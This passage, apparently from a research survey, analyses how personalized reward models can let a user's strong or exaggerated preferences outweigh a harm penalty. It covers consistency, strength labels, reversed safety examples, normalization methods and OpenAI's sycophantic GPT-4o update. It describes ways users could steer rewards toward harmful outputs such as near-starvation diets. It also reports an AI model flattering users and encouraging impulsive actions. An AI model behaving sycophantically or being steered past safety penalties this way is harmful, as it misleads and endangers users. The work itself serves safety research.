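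The estimated reward should rise as a user repeats the same choice, because a thousand identical choices are much better evidence of near-perfect consistency than ten. This becomes a problem when a designer subtracts a harm penalty from the estimate, because greater certainty about what the user will pick then counts as a stronger reason to supply it.

The result depends on how the designer sets up the loss. If the first term is an average over the user's choices instead of a sum, $n$ drops out, and a user who expresses only this one preference has a gap of 1.6 however often they repeat it. The gap then depends on the preference's share of the data. If the repeated choice makes up a tenth of the data and the other choices don't bear on it, the gap is only 0.4. Averaging stops the number of choices from inflating the reward, but a user who talks to the model about little except dieting still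 gets a larger gap than one with wider interests.

### Scales that differ between users

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) introduce a method for building personalized reward models in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. An encoder compresses a few of a user's choices into a vector of numbers, and a shared reward model uses that vector to score each response. They found that different user vectors produced rewards of "vastly different scales". This made it harder to train one policy for many users, and they could not tell where users disagreed by comparing raw scores. They replaced those scores with estimated win probabilities.

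This is direct evidence that the scale of a learned reward can vary between users, but Poddar and colleagues don't say how much it varied. They compared ways of rescaling the rewards in simulated control tasks, such as steering a point through a maze to a simulated user's favourite goal. Their language-model experiments measured only how accurately the reward model predicted choices. None of the experiments subtracted a harm penalty, so we can't infer from them how often differences in scale would cause a preference to override the penalty.

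Their numerical example also doesn't quite show that choices carry no information about scale. It compares a reward function that gives two options 100 and 50 with one that gives them 50 and 0. The second is the first shifted down by 50, so the gap is 50 in both, and any harm penalty would affect the choice in the same way. A change of scale would turn 100 and 50 into, say, 10 and 5. The gap would then be 5, and the Bradley–Terry model would assign the choice a different probability.

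The problem remains in practice even after this correction, because a short record of choices hardly distinguishes a reward gap of 5 from one of 50. The probability of ten identical choices in a row is 94% with a gap of 5 and practically 100% with a gap of 50. The data favour the larger gap so slightly that the network's starting weights, the regularization or the length of training can easily determine which gap is learned. A harmlessness penalty of 10 points would outweigh a gap of 5 but have almost no effect on the choices of a user with a gap of 50.

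### Few choices and unfamiliar responses

With so few choices per user, the overfitting that Cai and colleagues warn about tends to make reward gaps too large, but scarce data can also make them too small. In *Test-Time Personalization* (Zhang and He, 2026), a language model wrote several candidate texts in a user's style, and a reward model trained on that user's past writing picked the best one. For product reviews, 25% of users had personal reward models that gave nearly constant scores, which were almost useless for judging quality. This happened for no users with a model trained on everyone's data.

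The way these reward models learn helps explain the difference. Zhang and He trained them on ROUGE scores, which measure how many words a candidate shares with the text the user wrote, rather than on choices. A model that can't predict these scores does best by guessing the average, so it gives all candidates similar rewards. Bradley–Terry training has no target score, and a few consistent choices widen the gap between the rewards for chosen and rejected candidates. With an additive penalty, a user whose rewards are nearly equal gets whichever candidate the harm model scores lowest, while another user of the same system may have rewards that differ enough to outweigh the penalty.

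Zhang and He also found that, on a task that involved writing titles for scholarly papers, the personal reward models tended to score worse candidates higher on 37% of prompts. Personalization reduced this error, which the pooled model made on 46% of prompts. On prompts like these, generating more candidates makes the selected response worse, because a larger set is more likely to include a bad response that the reward model scores highly.

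Errors of this sort become more dangerous when a response is unlike anything the user has judged. Suppose someone has compared meal plans of 1,500 to 1,800 calories a day and, when two plans differ by 100 calories, picks the lower one 73% of the time. With enough comparisons, a reward model can accurately estimate this mild preference at 1 point per 100 calories. If the model extends the trend in a straight line, it will score a 600-calorie plan 9 points above a 1,500-calorie one. That is enough to outweigh the 3-point penalty from the wedding example three times over, even though the user has never seen a plan below 1,500 calories and might be appalled by one.

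Neural reward models aren't linear in calories, so their scores outside the data are harder to predict than a linear model's. But optimization favors high-scoring outputs, including those in regions the data don't cover. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats this as the central risk for both reward models and direct preference training. When $\beta$ is small, the KL term does little to keep the model away from 600-calorie plans. More choices between ordinary meal plans wouldn't correct the error either. The designer would need comparisons that include extreme plans, or a reward model that scores plans more conservatively when they are far from its data.

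### Users who never contradict themselves

Large collections of real people's repeated choices are scarce, so researchers often simulate users. Dong and colleagues studied two synthetic datasets, P-SOUPS, which gives its users opposite tastes in expertise, informativeness and style, and Personal-LLM, which uses eight existing reward models as stand-ins for people. The simulated users in both are perfectly consistent by design. Dong and colleagues think that human consistency probably doesn't exceed 0.9. They base this figure on a reliability coefficient for survey answers, so we can't treat it as a 90% choice probability and convert it into a reward gap of 2.2. Still, it suggests that real choices contain noise that simulated ones lack.

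Poddar and colleagues' Pets dataset is an especially clear example. It has two groups of simulated users, who agree that birds are the best pet and rabbits the worst. One group always prefers dogs to cats, and the other always prefers the reverse. Variational preference learning ranked 100% of the test pairs correctly, a perfect score by the usual measure. However, a reward model that ranks all its training pairs correctly can always reduce its loss by widening the gap between the two rewards in each pair.

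If designers train the shared parts of a reward model on synthetic data, the consistency of simulated users could affect real ones. A simulated user who chooses a dog over a cat once will always do so, so the model may learn to produce a large reward gap after two or three choices. It may then do the same for a real person who might have chosen differently the next day. This is an inference from how the loss works. Dong and colleagues warn more generally that perfect consistency is an idealization that may not hold in real applications.

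### Losses that enlarge strong preferences

Some designers collect more than a bare choice. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had annotators mark the preferred response as slightly better, better or much better, which they coded as a strength $m$ of 1, 2 or 3. They compared the usual Bradley–Terry loss with two losses that use this label:

$$\text{margin: } -\log\sigma(\Delta-m)\qquad\qquad \text{scaled: } -m\log\sigma(\Delta)$$

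Here $\Delta$ is the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The margin loss trains the model toward a larger gap when the label is stronger. Suppose a user picks the drastic answer 90% of the time and marks every choice as "much better", including the 10% that go the other way. The usual loss gives a gap of 2.2, and the margin loss gives about 5.1. With $\lambda=5$ and a cost gap of 1, the harmlessness penalty is 5, so the strength label alone is enough to make the drastic answer win.

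The scaled loss works more like repetition, as Wang and colleagues point out. A choice marked "much better" counts three times. Without regularization, the gap stays at 2.2 if all the labels are equally strong. But if the user marks nine drastic choices as "much better" and one moderate choice as "slightly better", the weighted record is 27 to 1 and the gap rises to 3.3. Under the regularized loss from the repetition example, 100 identical choices with the strongest label count as 300, which raises the gap from 5.2 to 6.2.

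Designers have good reason to use such losses. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models rank better responses higher, a model trained with the scaled loss scored 92.7, while models trained from the same language model with the other two losses each scored 91.5. Wang and colleagues' best model used the scaled loss, and its rewards on the benchmark's responses ranged from −33.5 to 2.7. This range shows that the scores have no natural interval that a designer could use to choose $\lambda$. It doesn't show a 36-point gap between two answers to one question, because it covers many prompts and scores for different prompts aren't comparable.

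Strength labels provide information that choices alone don't, but people use them differently. In Wang and colleagues' raw data, agreement between annotators on direction and strength was only 0.489, where 1 is perfect agreement. They raised it to 0.878 by collecting several annotations for each pair, keeping the three most similar and discarding pairs without a clear result. A personal reward comes from one person, so there are no other annotators to compare with. Someone who calls everything "much better" gets a larger reward than someone who rarely uses the phrase.

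Hong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, enlarge the gaps without any strength labels. Their method learns a scaling factor $\tau$ for each pair, and they prove that the best reward gap is

$$\Delta r=\tau\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The factor $\tau$ is at its lower limit when the preference is ambiguous and at its upper limit when it is clear. Hong and colleagues set these limits to 0.1 and 5 to illustrate the loss. With those values, if a pair on which the user is 99% consistent counts as clear, its gap is 23 instead of 4.6. An ambiguous 55% preference gets a gap of 0.02 instead of 0.2. The upper limit keeps $\tau$ finite but doesn't cap the gap, because the logarithm still goes to infinity as $p$ approaches 1.

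Hong and colleagues designed the method to produce better policies, and it did in their experiments on robot control and text generation. They see its ability to learn arbitrarily large reward differences as an advantage over losses that stop at a fixed margin. They may be right when the reward is used on its own. But if a designer subtracts a fixed harm penalty, the same ability lets the reward differences for the clearest preferences exceed that penalty. None of these losses was meant for personal rewards with a harm penalty, so this argument is about what would happen if someone combined them.

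### Deliberate exaggeration

Users can also enlarge their rewards on purpose. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study a shared model shaped by the choices of several people, any of whom can misrepresent their preferences. They prove that, in the worst case, one person who does this can make the resulting policy almost arbitrarily bad for the group. In their example, a person who disagrees with everyone else gains influence by pretending to care strongly about a feature that nobody, including that person, cares about.

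They also prove that, in the worst case, any method under which honesty is always the best strategy achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average welfare, where $k$ is the number of people. This limit comes from conflict between people who must share a policy. It doesn't restrict what can be achieved for a user with their own model, because $1/k$ is then 1.

With a personal model, the harm penalty creates a conflict between the user and the designer. In best-of-N selection without a penalty, multiplying all of a user's rewards by ten doesn't change which response wins, so the user gains nothing by exaggerating. With a penalty, exaggerating can make a harmful response win, because a larger reward can outweigh the penalty. The user can do this by overstating how reliably they prefer a response, without misstating which response they prefer.

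How likely users are to give strategic feedback depends on how much they know about the system. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) notes that people may have less incentive to vote strategically when they don't know the voting rule or how others will vote. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes annotators as strategic once they understand how their feedback is combined. Both papers discuss feedback from groups, where a strategic person may need to predict what others will do, but a user with a personal reward only needs to notice that choosing the same way every time makes the model more compliant.

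This literature is theoretical, so it shows what people could gain from exaggerating but not how often they do it. For example, if a user honestly picks the drastic answer over the moderate one 90% of the time, the learned reward gap settles at around 2.2, well short of a 5-point penalty. If the same user exaggerates by always picking the drastic one, the gap passes 5 after 75 choices under the regularized loss from the repetition example.

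## What experiments and one deployed model show

A direct test of whether strong preferences override a harm penalty would need users who want the same harmful thing but choose it with different consistency. One user might pick the near-starvation diet 70% of the time, another 99% of the time, and a third user always. An experimenter would learn a personal reward for each user, subtract the same harm cost at the same weight, and count the harmful responses each user receives. If the override inequality describes real systems, harmful responses should be rare for users whose reward gap is below $\lambda\Delta c$ and common for users whose gap is well above it. Multiplying one user's rewards by a constant and repeating the run would separate the effect of reward scale from that of taste. A run without the penalty would show how much harm the penalty had prevented.

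Four studies and one company's account of a faulty update provide only indirect evidence on whether strong personal preferences can outweigh a harmlessness penalty. Some vary the weight of a safety term but use the same reward for every user, while others personalize the reward but don't subtract a penalty from it. None reports how often a language model gave harmful responses to each of several users.

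### Seven fixed weights

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small chat model from 2023, once with each of seven fixed penalty weights (0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100). GPT-4 then compared each trained model's answers with the original's, separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Weights of 0.01 and 0.5 over-optimized helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and weights of 5, 10 and 100 did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but those models still improved less than one trained with an adaptive weight, which adjusts during training to keep the average harm score within a limit.

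The highest weights also depended heavily on an imperfect harm model. The model from the first training round correctly classified 95.6% of responses as safe or harmful, but it agreed with crowdworkers on which of two responses was more harmful only 74.5% of the time.

Everyone in this experiment shared one helpfulness reward, but the result suggests what could happen when rewards differ in scale. If one user's rewards are $s$ times as large as another's, the first user's objective is

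$$s\,r-\lambda c-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}} \;=\; s\left(r-\frac{\lambda}{s}\,c-\frac{\beta}{s}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\right)$$

The factor outside the brackets doesn't affect which policy is best. With $\lambda=1$ and $s=4$, the first user therefore gets the model that the second would get with a penalty weight of 0.25 and a KL coefficient a quarter as large. In Dai and colleagues' experiment, even a weight of 0.5 was too low. A user whose rewards are a quarter of the usual size gets an effective weight of 4, close to the 5 that was too high. A fourfold difference in scale could therefore push the effective weight outside the useful range, although that range would probably be different for another reward or language model.

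After three rounds of training with the adaptive weight, crowdworkers judged 2.45% of the model's responses harmful, compared with 53.08% for the original model. The drop can't be attributed entirely to the adaptive weight, because each round also used new preference data and, from the second round on, researchers added prompts that had got past the model's safeguards. In a personalized system, a low average also doesn't rule out a high rate of harmful responses for some users. If one user in forty received only harmful responses and everyone else received none, the overall rate would be 2.5%.

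### Ten weights in control tasks

*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* varies the weight more finely, in six simulated control tasks. In one, a ball has to reach a target without entering hazardous regions. In another, a four-legged robot has to run fast in a given direction without breaking a speed limit. Simulated users compare pairs of recorded runs. Each user has a goal of their own, such as a particular speed or direction, and all of them dislike unsafe states. Lin and Brown fit a single reward $\hat r$ to everybody's choices and combine it with the reward for a new task, which ignores safety:

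$$(1-\omega)\,r_{\text{new}}+\omega\,\hat r$$

The roles are the reverse of those in a personalized language model. Here the learned reward carries the safety signal, and a hand-written task reward takes the place of the personal preference. A small $\omega$ therefore corresponds to a small penalty weight.

The table gives averages over the six tasks when all users contribute equal amounts of data. A task reward of 1 matches that of an agent trained with access to the true safety signal, and a violation score of 1 matches that of an agent trained on the task reward alone.

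| Training signal | Task reward | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Task reward and pooled choices, ω = 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Task reward and pooled choices, average over ten weights | 1.07 | 0.35 |
| Task reward and choices about safety only | 1.04 | 0.01 |
| Composed skills, two versions | 0.93 and 0.92 | 0.03 and 0.02 |

Equal weighting kept violations low but reduced the agents' task reward by almost a fifth. Across all ten weights, agents tended to either do the task well or follow the safety rules, but not both. The worst case was HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, whose violations averaged 1.17 across the weights, more than with no safety signal.

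Lin and Brown found that the learned reward was often much larger than the task reward, so they penalized large outputs during training and then normalized the scores. The results still depended heavily on the weight $\omega$. Some dependence is unavoidable when two goals conflict, but it meant they couldn't determine which weight to use just by putting the rewards on similar scales.

However, adding a safety term to a reward can work well. In one comparison, the simulated users judged only safety, and Lin and Brown added the reward learned from those judgments to the task reward. The agents did about as well as those trained with the true safety signal. A personalized language model with a separate harm model resembles this setup more than the pooled one, so the result is some evidence for the additive penalty. But the task rewards were formulas whose values had a known size, unlike a reward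 learned from one person's choices. Reaching the target earned 1 point per step, and matching a target speed earned at most 1.

Lin and Brown set the penalty in the simulated users' own preferences at 10 points per unsafe step. In the task of running at a target speed, users compared stretches of 64 steps, so the penalty would have needed to exceed 128 points to satisfy the theorem on sufficient penalties. Yet agents trained directly on the task reward minus the 10-point penalty had, on average, about 1% as many violations as agents trained without it. The theorem covers the worst case, and these tasks were evidently far from it. Lin and Brown avoided larger penalties because these significantly harmed exploration, meaning that the agents tried too few actions to learn the task well.

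### One group with ten times the data

Lin and Brown then let one goal dominate the data, with ten times as many comparisons as each of the others. Averaged over the ten weights, the task reward fell from 1.07 to 0.93 and violations rose from 0.35 to 0.45. When $\omega$ was large, the agents stayed safe but did well only on tasks that resembled the majority's goal. When $\omega$ was small, they earned high rewards but broke the safety rules on many tasks.

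These averages make the effect on safety look more certain than it is. About three quarters of the rise in violations came from the target-speed task, where the score went from 0.03 to 0.47 with a standard deviation of 0.47 over three training runs. When agents could gather new experience during training instead of learning from a fixed dataset, the average task reward fell from 1.15 to 0.83, but violations barely changed, from 0.34 to 0.32. Unequal data clearly made agents worse at what the minority wanted, but with only three runs per setting, it is hard to tell whether it also made them less safe.

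Giving each user a separate reward model would avoid this problem, but many personalized systems share basis rewards among their users. Heavy users could shape these shared rewards and thereby change the reward gaps of people who rarely use the system. This is a guess based on the control tasks, since Lin and Brown didn't study basis rewards.

In a small test with text, one simulated user supplied 80% of the comparisons and another supplied 20%. The only prompt was a request for a few words about a pet, and the policy picked one of two prepared responses. In half of the test pairs, one response ended with a harmful statement, such as encouragement to abuse animals. A policy trained only to favour certain animals picked the harmful response in 24% of all pairs, or about half of the pairs that had one. Adding the learned reward at $\omega=0.25$ reduced the share of all pairs only to 22%.

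The override inequality may explain this. At that weight, picking the favoured animal earns 0.75 points, while each point of the learned reward adds 0.25. When the harmful response is about the favoured animal, the safe response scores higher overall only if its learned reward is more than 3 points higher, and the small drop suggests that it seldom was. The task reward here could never exceed 1, so a known limit on the reward helps little if the safety term has too little weight.

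### Composing policies instead of adding rewards

Lin and Brown's own method replaces the sum with a set of skills learned from the users' choices. Each skill matches the behaviour that one type of user seems to prefer. For a new task, a second policy, trained only on the task reward, chooses a skill at each step. Because all the simulated users avoid unsafe states, all the skills should avoid them too. A very large task reward can then change which skill the policy chooses, but it can't make the policy take an unsafe action that no skill contains.

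Both versions of the method kept violations at 0.02 to 0.03 of the level without a safety signal, and earned 7 to 8% less task reward than agents trained with the true signal. When one goal supplied ten times the data, the average task reward fell by no more than 0.02 and violations reached at most 0.04. In the text experiment, the method never picked a harmful response, but its task reward was 0.75, compared with 0.95 for the policy that ignored safety. The method also has a tuning weight, which keeps the selected skills close to those in the users' data, but performance was much less sensitive to this weight than to $\omega$.

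All of this relies on users agreeing about safety. When Lin and Brown flipped some of the users' choices at random, violations increased. A user who consistently prefers near-starvation diets would be a bigger problem than random flips, because the method would learn a skill for recommending them. Composing policies therefore helps when the task reward doesn't account for harm, but it offers no obvious protection when a user wants the harmful response.

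### Safety lost inside the personal reward

The override inequality takes the reward gap as given. Personalization can also push that gap toward harm, even for users who have no preference for harmful responses, before any penalty is subtracted.

Dong and colleagues found that training a reward model on individual users' choices lowered its accuracy on safety and reasoning tests by up to 20%. They started with a model that others had already trained to rank safe and well-reasoned responses highly, trained a separate version on each user's choices, and tested these versions on RewardBench. They compared eight personalization methods but ran this test on only one, so the results don't show which method lowers accuracy the most.

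The losses were substantial on P-SOUPS and Personal-LLM, where the reward models also became much better at predicting users' choices. On TL;DR, in which five annotators compared summaries of Reddit posts, both kinds of accuracy stayed about the same.

Dong and colleagues connect this to how much room each dataset leaves for personalization. On every comparison in P-SOUPS, at least one user disagrees with the others. The same is true of 87% of comparisons in Personal-LLM and 49% in TL;DR. A stricter measure counts only comparisons where at least 30% of users depart from the majority, which gives 98% for P-SOUPS, 27% for TL;DR and 16% for Personal-LLM. By this measure, TL;DR ranks above Personal-LLM, even though safety fell with Personal-LLM and not with TL;DR. TL;DR also differs from the other two in covering only summaries and having real annotators, whereas their users are simulated and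 never contradict themselves. Three datasets are too few to tell which of these differences matters.

P-SOUPS is the more worrying case because its users' preferences concern expertise, informativeness and style, and none is a preference for harm. The further training probably overwrote part of what the reward model had learned about safety because nothing in the new data required that knowledge.

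A reward model can become less accurate without its preferences outweighing a harm penalty. Suppose the original model scores a refusal 3 points above dangerous instructions. A 5-point penalty on the instructions increases the refusal's lead to 8 points. If personalization makes the model score the instructions 1 point above the refusal, RewardBench records an error, but the refusal still wins by 4 points once the penalty is applied. Because accuracy doesn't reflect the size of the score gap, we can't tell from Dong and colleagues' results how many of these errors would remain after a penalty.

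Some loss of safety may come from how people give feedback. Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers give a single overall preference, as users of a personalized system normally would, instead of judging helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Training on these overall preferences made the model notably more helpful but improved its harmlessness much less than the method that used separate judgments. Crowdworkers also agreed less often on overall preferences (61.7%) than on helpfulness (69.0%) or safety (66.5%) judged separately. A personal reward learned from overall preferences may therefore reflect a user's dislike of harmful answers only weakly.

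### Reversed safety examples

A user who does prefer harmful answers can push a flexible reward model much further toward favoring them. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) trained a reward model to read example choices and score new responses by the standard those choices reflect.

The researchers reversed the labels in two collections of answer pairs compared on safety, helpfulness and honesty, so that the more harmful or less honest answer counted as preferred. They gave the model between 1 and 64 reversed examples and tested it on other pairs from the same collection. The model agreed with the reversed labels more often as it received more examples, reaching as much as 89% agreement.

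This differs from the earlier finding by Wang, Zhao and colleagues that swapping the labels on a user's examples changed only 14% of a reward model's correct predictions. The likely reason is that Hong and colleagues trained their model with such examples in its input. When they gave the same kind of examples to two ordinary reward models, the examples didn't help, and one model's accuracy on a general benchmark fell from 70.2% with no examples to 67.8% with 64. A reward model that is unaffected by the user's examples is hard to push towards favoring harmful responses, but it is also of little use for personalization.

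The model also responds to mixed evidence. Hong and colleagues varied the share of reversed examples from none to all and measured how often the model followed the reversed standard on pairs of answers to moral dilemmas. On average, this rate differed from the share of reversed examples by 9.9 percentage points with 8 examples and by 7.6 points with 64. If 30% of a user's examples were reversed, the reward would therefore favor the reversed side on very roughly 30% of such pairs.

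Training examples can make a reward model worse at favouring refusals of harmful requests even when none of them favour harm. In another experiment, Hong and colleagues mixed examples of answering harmless requests with examples of refusing harmful ones. As the share of the first kind grew, the reward model got better at favouring answers to harmless requests and worse at favouring refusals of harmful ones. Someone who has only rewarded useful answers could therefore end up with a personal reward that is too lenient towards dangerous ones. With the better of two underlying language models, however, some mixtures gave high accuracy on both kinds of request.

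All these figures describe which of two responses scores higher. Hong and colleagues didn't subtract a harm penalty from the steered reward or use that reward to train a model to give harmful answers. Their training loss limits the model's confidence, but they didn't test whether this would help keep a harm penalty effective. They conclude that developers should restrict access to unsafe examples, monitor for misuse and keep safety filters or refusal rules in force whatever preference the reward model infers.

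### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a training process that scores each response by combining several weighted reward signals. The update it examines added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company added that user ratings sometimes favour more agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

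A new signal can have this effect without any change to the old one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the primary signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the ratings score the flattering answer 3 points above the frank one. If the ratings have a weight of 0.2, they contribute 0.6 points and the frank answer wins. At a weight of 0.4, they contribute 1.2 points and the flattering answer wins. OpenAI hasn't published the real weights or the size of the signals, so outsiders can't check how closely the update followed this pattern. Several changes also went out at once, so the ratings may not have been the main cause.

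The ratings came from ChatGPT's users as a group and shaped a model that everyone shared, so this case isn't a per-user override either. OpenAI's first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, observes that one default personality can't suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. The incident illustrates that a reward based on what people like can outweigh another reward that keeps behaviour within bounds, in a product of that size and with an experienced team in charge. OpenAI also reports that users' stored memories made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect, and the memory feature doesn't involve a personal reward.

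The update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy specifically, and the company released the update because users had responded well. Trials of this kind would probably be even less informative about overrides in a personalized system. Someone who always picks the near-starvation diet is likely to give it a thumbs-up, and if few other users want such advice, the average harm score will hardly change.

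## How normalization changes the weight of safety

Much of the size of a learned personal reward comes from accidents of training, so a natural remedy is to normalize the reward before subtracting the harm penalty. To normalize a set of scores, one subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation, which measures how widely they spread. The designer can treat the harm score the same way. With standard deviations $s_r$ for the personal reward and $s_c$ for the harm score, a harmful response outscores a safe one when

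$$\frac{\Delta r}{s_r}>\lambda\,\frac{\Delta c}{s_c},\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \Delta r>\lambda\,\frac{s_r}{s_c}\,\Delta c$$

The means cancel, but the standard deviations remain, so the effective penalty weight is $\lambda s_r/s_c$. Setting $\lambda=5$ therefore doesn't by itself determine how much personal reward one unit of harm offsets. That also depends on which scores are used to compute the standard deviations, such as those from every user, one user, or a few responses to the current prompt.

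Suppose a model writes four responses to one user's prompt. Three are safe, with a personal reward of 0 and a harm score of 0. The fourth is harmful, with a personal reward of 8 and a harm score of 1. Without normalization, the combined scores at $\lambda=5$ are 0, 0, 0 and 3, so the harmful response scores highest.

### One scale for everyone, or one for each user

Dividing every personal reward by a single standard deviation, taken over all users, only changes the units. If that standard deviation is 2, the reward of 8 becomes 4, and the 5-point penalty outweighs it. Raising $\lambda$ to 10 without changing the rewards would have the same effect. A user with a reward of 20 still gets the harmful response, because the scales of different users' rewards still differ by the same ratio.

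Normalizing the harm score over all responses makes the penalty depend on how common harm is. If half of all responses are harmful, a harm score of 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the penalty is $2\lambda$ larger for a harmful response than for a harmless one. If one in a hundred is harmful, the standard deviation is about 0.1 and the difference is about $10\lambda$. As training makes harm rarer, the same $\lambda$ can therefore penalize a harmful response five times as heavily.

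Giving each user a separate scale deals with the differences between users directly. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Correctness to Preference*, do this for agents that plan and use tools on a user's behalf. Their method, PARPO, keeps a running mean $m_u$ and variance $v_u$ of each user's personal rewards. It scores the $i$-th response to a prompt as

$$A_i=\frac{r_u(x,y_i)-b}{\sqrt{v_u}+\epsilon}$$

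Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The baseline $b$ is the same for all responses to the prompt. It is the larger of their mean reward and a value somewhat below $m_u$. The result is an advantage. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. PARPO normalizes a shared reward for task quality separately and adds the two advantages with fixed weights.

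On ETAPP, a benchmark for personal assistants, a judge gave the full system a score of 0.771. The score fell to 0.725 when Zhang and colleagues kept the two rewards separate but dropped the users' running statistics. This supports per-user scaling as a way to personalize. The experiment doesn't test whether the scaling protects safety, because the shared reward measured quality rather than harm.

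In principle, normalization should protect against arbitrary differences in the scale of users' rewards. Multiplying all of a user's rewards by ten also multiplies their standard deviation by ten, so the normalized rewards stay the same. A user would gain nothing by exaggerating every preference equally.

The harmlessness penalty is less able to offset a single strong preference. Suppose 99 of a user's last 100 responses scored 0 and one scored 8. The standard deviation is 0.8, so normalization turns the 8 into 10, which outweighs the 5-point penalty. Someone with strong tastes about everything might have a standard deviation of 4, and the same reward of 8 would become 2. If that reward were for a near-starvation diet, an easygoing person with no other strong preferences would get the diet, but an opinionated person would not.

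### GRPO: normalizing the sum

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, takes its statistics from a group of $G$ responses that the model writes to the same prompt. When there are several rewards, designers usually add them up first. With $S_i=r_u(x,y_i)-\lambda c(x,y_i)$, the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{S_i-\operatorname{mean}(S)}{\operatorname{std}(S)}$$

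In the four-response example, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 1.30. The harmful response gets (3 − 0.75)/1.30 = +1.73, and each safe one gets −0.58. (Some implementations compute the standard deviation with $G-1$ in place of $G$, which changes the sizes slightly but not the signs.)

GRPO subtracts one number from all the scores and divides them by another, which doesn't change their order, so the override inequality stays the same. But normalization does change how the advantage responds to $\lambda$. At $\lambda=7.9$, the harmful response leads by only 0.1 points but still has an advantage of +1.73, which falls to −1.73 at $\lambda=8.1$.

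In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) describe this as a distortion of the weights. They prove that normalizing the sum is the same as normalizing each term separately and then multiplying its weight by the ratio of the term's standard deviation to the sum's. In the example, this changes the personal reward's weight from 1 to 2.67 and the harm score's from 5 to 1.67. Harm was supposed to count five times as much as the user's preference, but it counts about 0.6 times as much. This is awkward for an adaptive penalty weight like that of Dai and colleagues, because raising the weight in this group has no effect until it passes 8, when the result reverses.

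Near the reversal, noise can determine the advantages. At exactly $\lambda=8$ the preference and the penalty cancel, so all four responses score 0. If a random error adds 0.01 to one of the safe responses, that response gets the full advantage of +1.73. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) warns more generally that rewards that pull in opposite directions can shrink the shared denominator towards zero and turn noise into large advantages.

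Ignoring the size of a lead also changes how much protection the starting model provides, because the KL term usually stays outside the normalization. Suppose that every response is either safe or harmful, with the scores in the example, and that groups have four responses. Averaged over groups, GRPO then pushes towards the harmful response as strongly as an unnormalized lead of about 1.7 points would, whether the actual lead is 3 points or 0.01. If the starting model is 1,000 times as likely to give a safe response as a harmful one, then at $\beta=0.1$ a lead of 0.01 would raise the chance of harm from 0.10% to 0.11% without normalization, but GRPO makes the harmful response practically certain. Normalization has the opposite effect on large leads. With the same starting model and $\beta=1$, a lead of 12 would make the harmful response 99% likely without normalization, but its chance is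 0.6% with GRPO.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) confirms that normalization can change where training settles, not only how fast. With two responses per group, GRPO keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards. The paper calculates that normalization moves the point where training settles by up to 0.19 in a task where two answers compete, and trained models with nine billion parameters settled within 0.01 of the calculated points.

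Designers usually divide by the standard deviation for reasons unrelated to safety. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes the division as an adaptive step size, which speeds up training by taking larger steps on prompts where the optimizer can tolerate them. On mathematics problems, the division helped models with 1.5 billion parameters, but at 7 billion the researchers found no statistically detectable difference between normalization schemes. A designer who wants to preserve the size of the lead may therefore lose little by leaving the division out of a larger model's training, at least with a single reward.

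### CorrGRPO: scaling by correlation

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, observe that a term with a large scale dominates GRPO's denominator. Their method, released in September 2026, keeps the numerator and replaces the standard deviation with a number based on the correlations between the terms. For a personal reward and a harm penalty, that gives

$$A_i=\frac{S_i-\operatorname{mean}(S)}{\sqrt{2+2\rho}+\epsilon}$$

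where $\rho$ is the correlation, across the group, between the personal reward and the harm score with its sign reversed. When the two terms agree, $\rho$ is near 1 and the updates are smaller. When they conflict, $\rho$ is near −1 and the updates are larger.

Hu and colleagues show that the result is always GRPO's advantage times a positive factor, so the harmful response keeps the highest advantage. In the example, the response that the user likes is also the only harmful one, so $\rho=-1$ and the denominator is just $\epsilon$. The published code puts a stabilizer of one millionth under the square root, which would make the denominator 0.001 and the harmful response's advantage about 2,250. Changing the personal rewards to 0, 1, 2 and 8 makes the case less extreme, but the harmful response's advantage is still 6.6, compared with 1.3 under GRPO. The training objective limits how far one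 update can move the model, but the move would still be toward the harmful response.

The reported results on safety are nevertheless mostly good. Hu and colleagues trained three models to complete tasks while resisting malicious instructions hidden in the output of their tools. On InjecAgent, a benchmark they didn't train on, attacks succeeded 5.5%, 6.2% and 8.0% of the time, compared with 8.8%, 13.5% and 13.9% after training with GRPO. Results in the training environment were more mixed. When there was no attack, the smallest model completed 95% of tasks instead of 52%, but its attack success rate rose from 0% to 1.5%. The rate also rose for the second model, from 0.3% to 1.3%, and fell for the third, from 2.1% to 1.5%.

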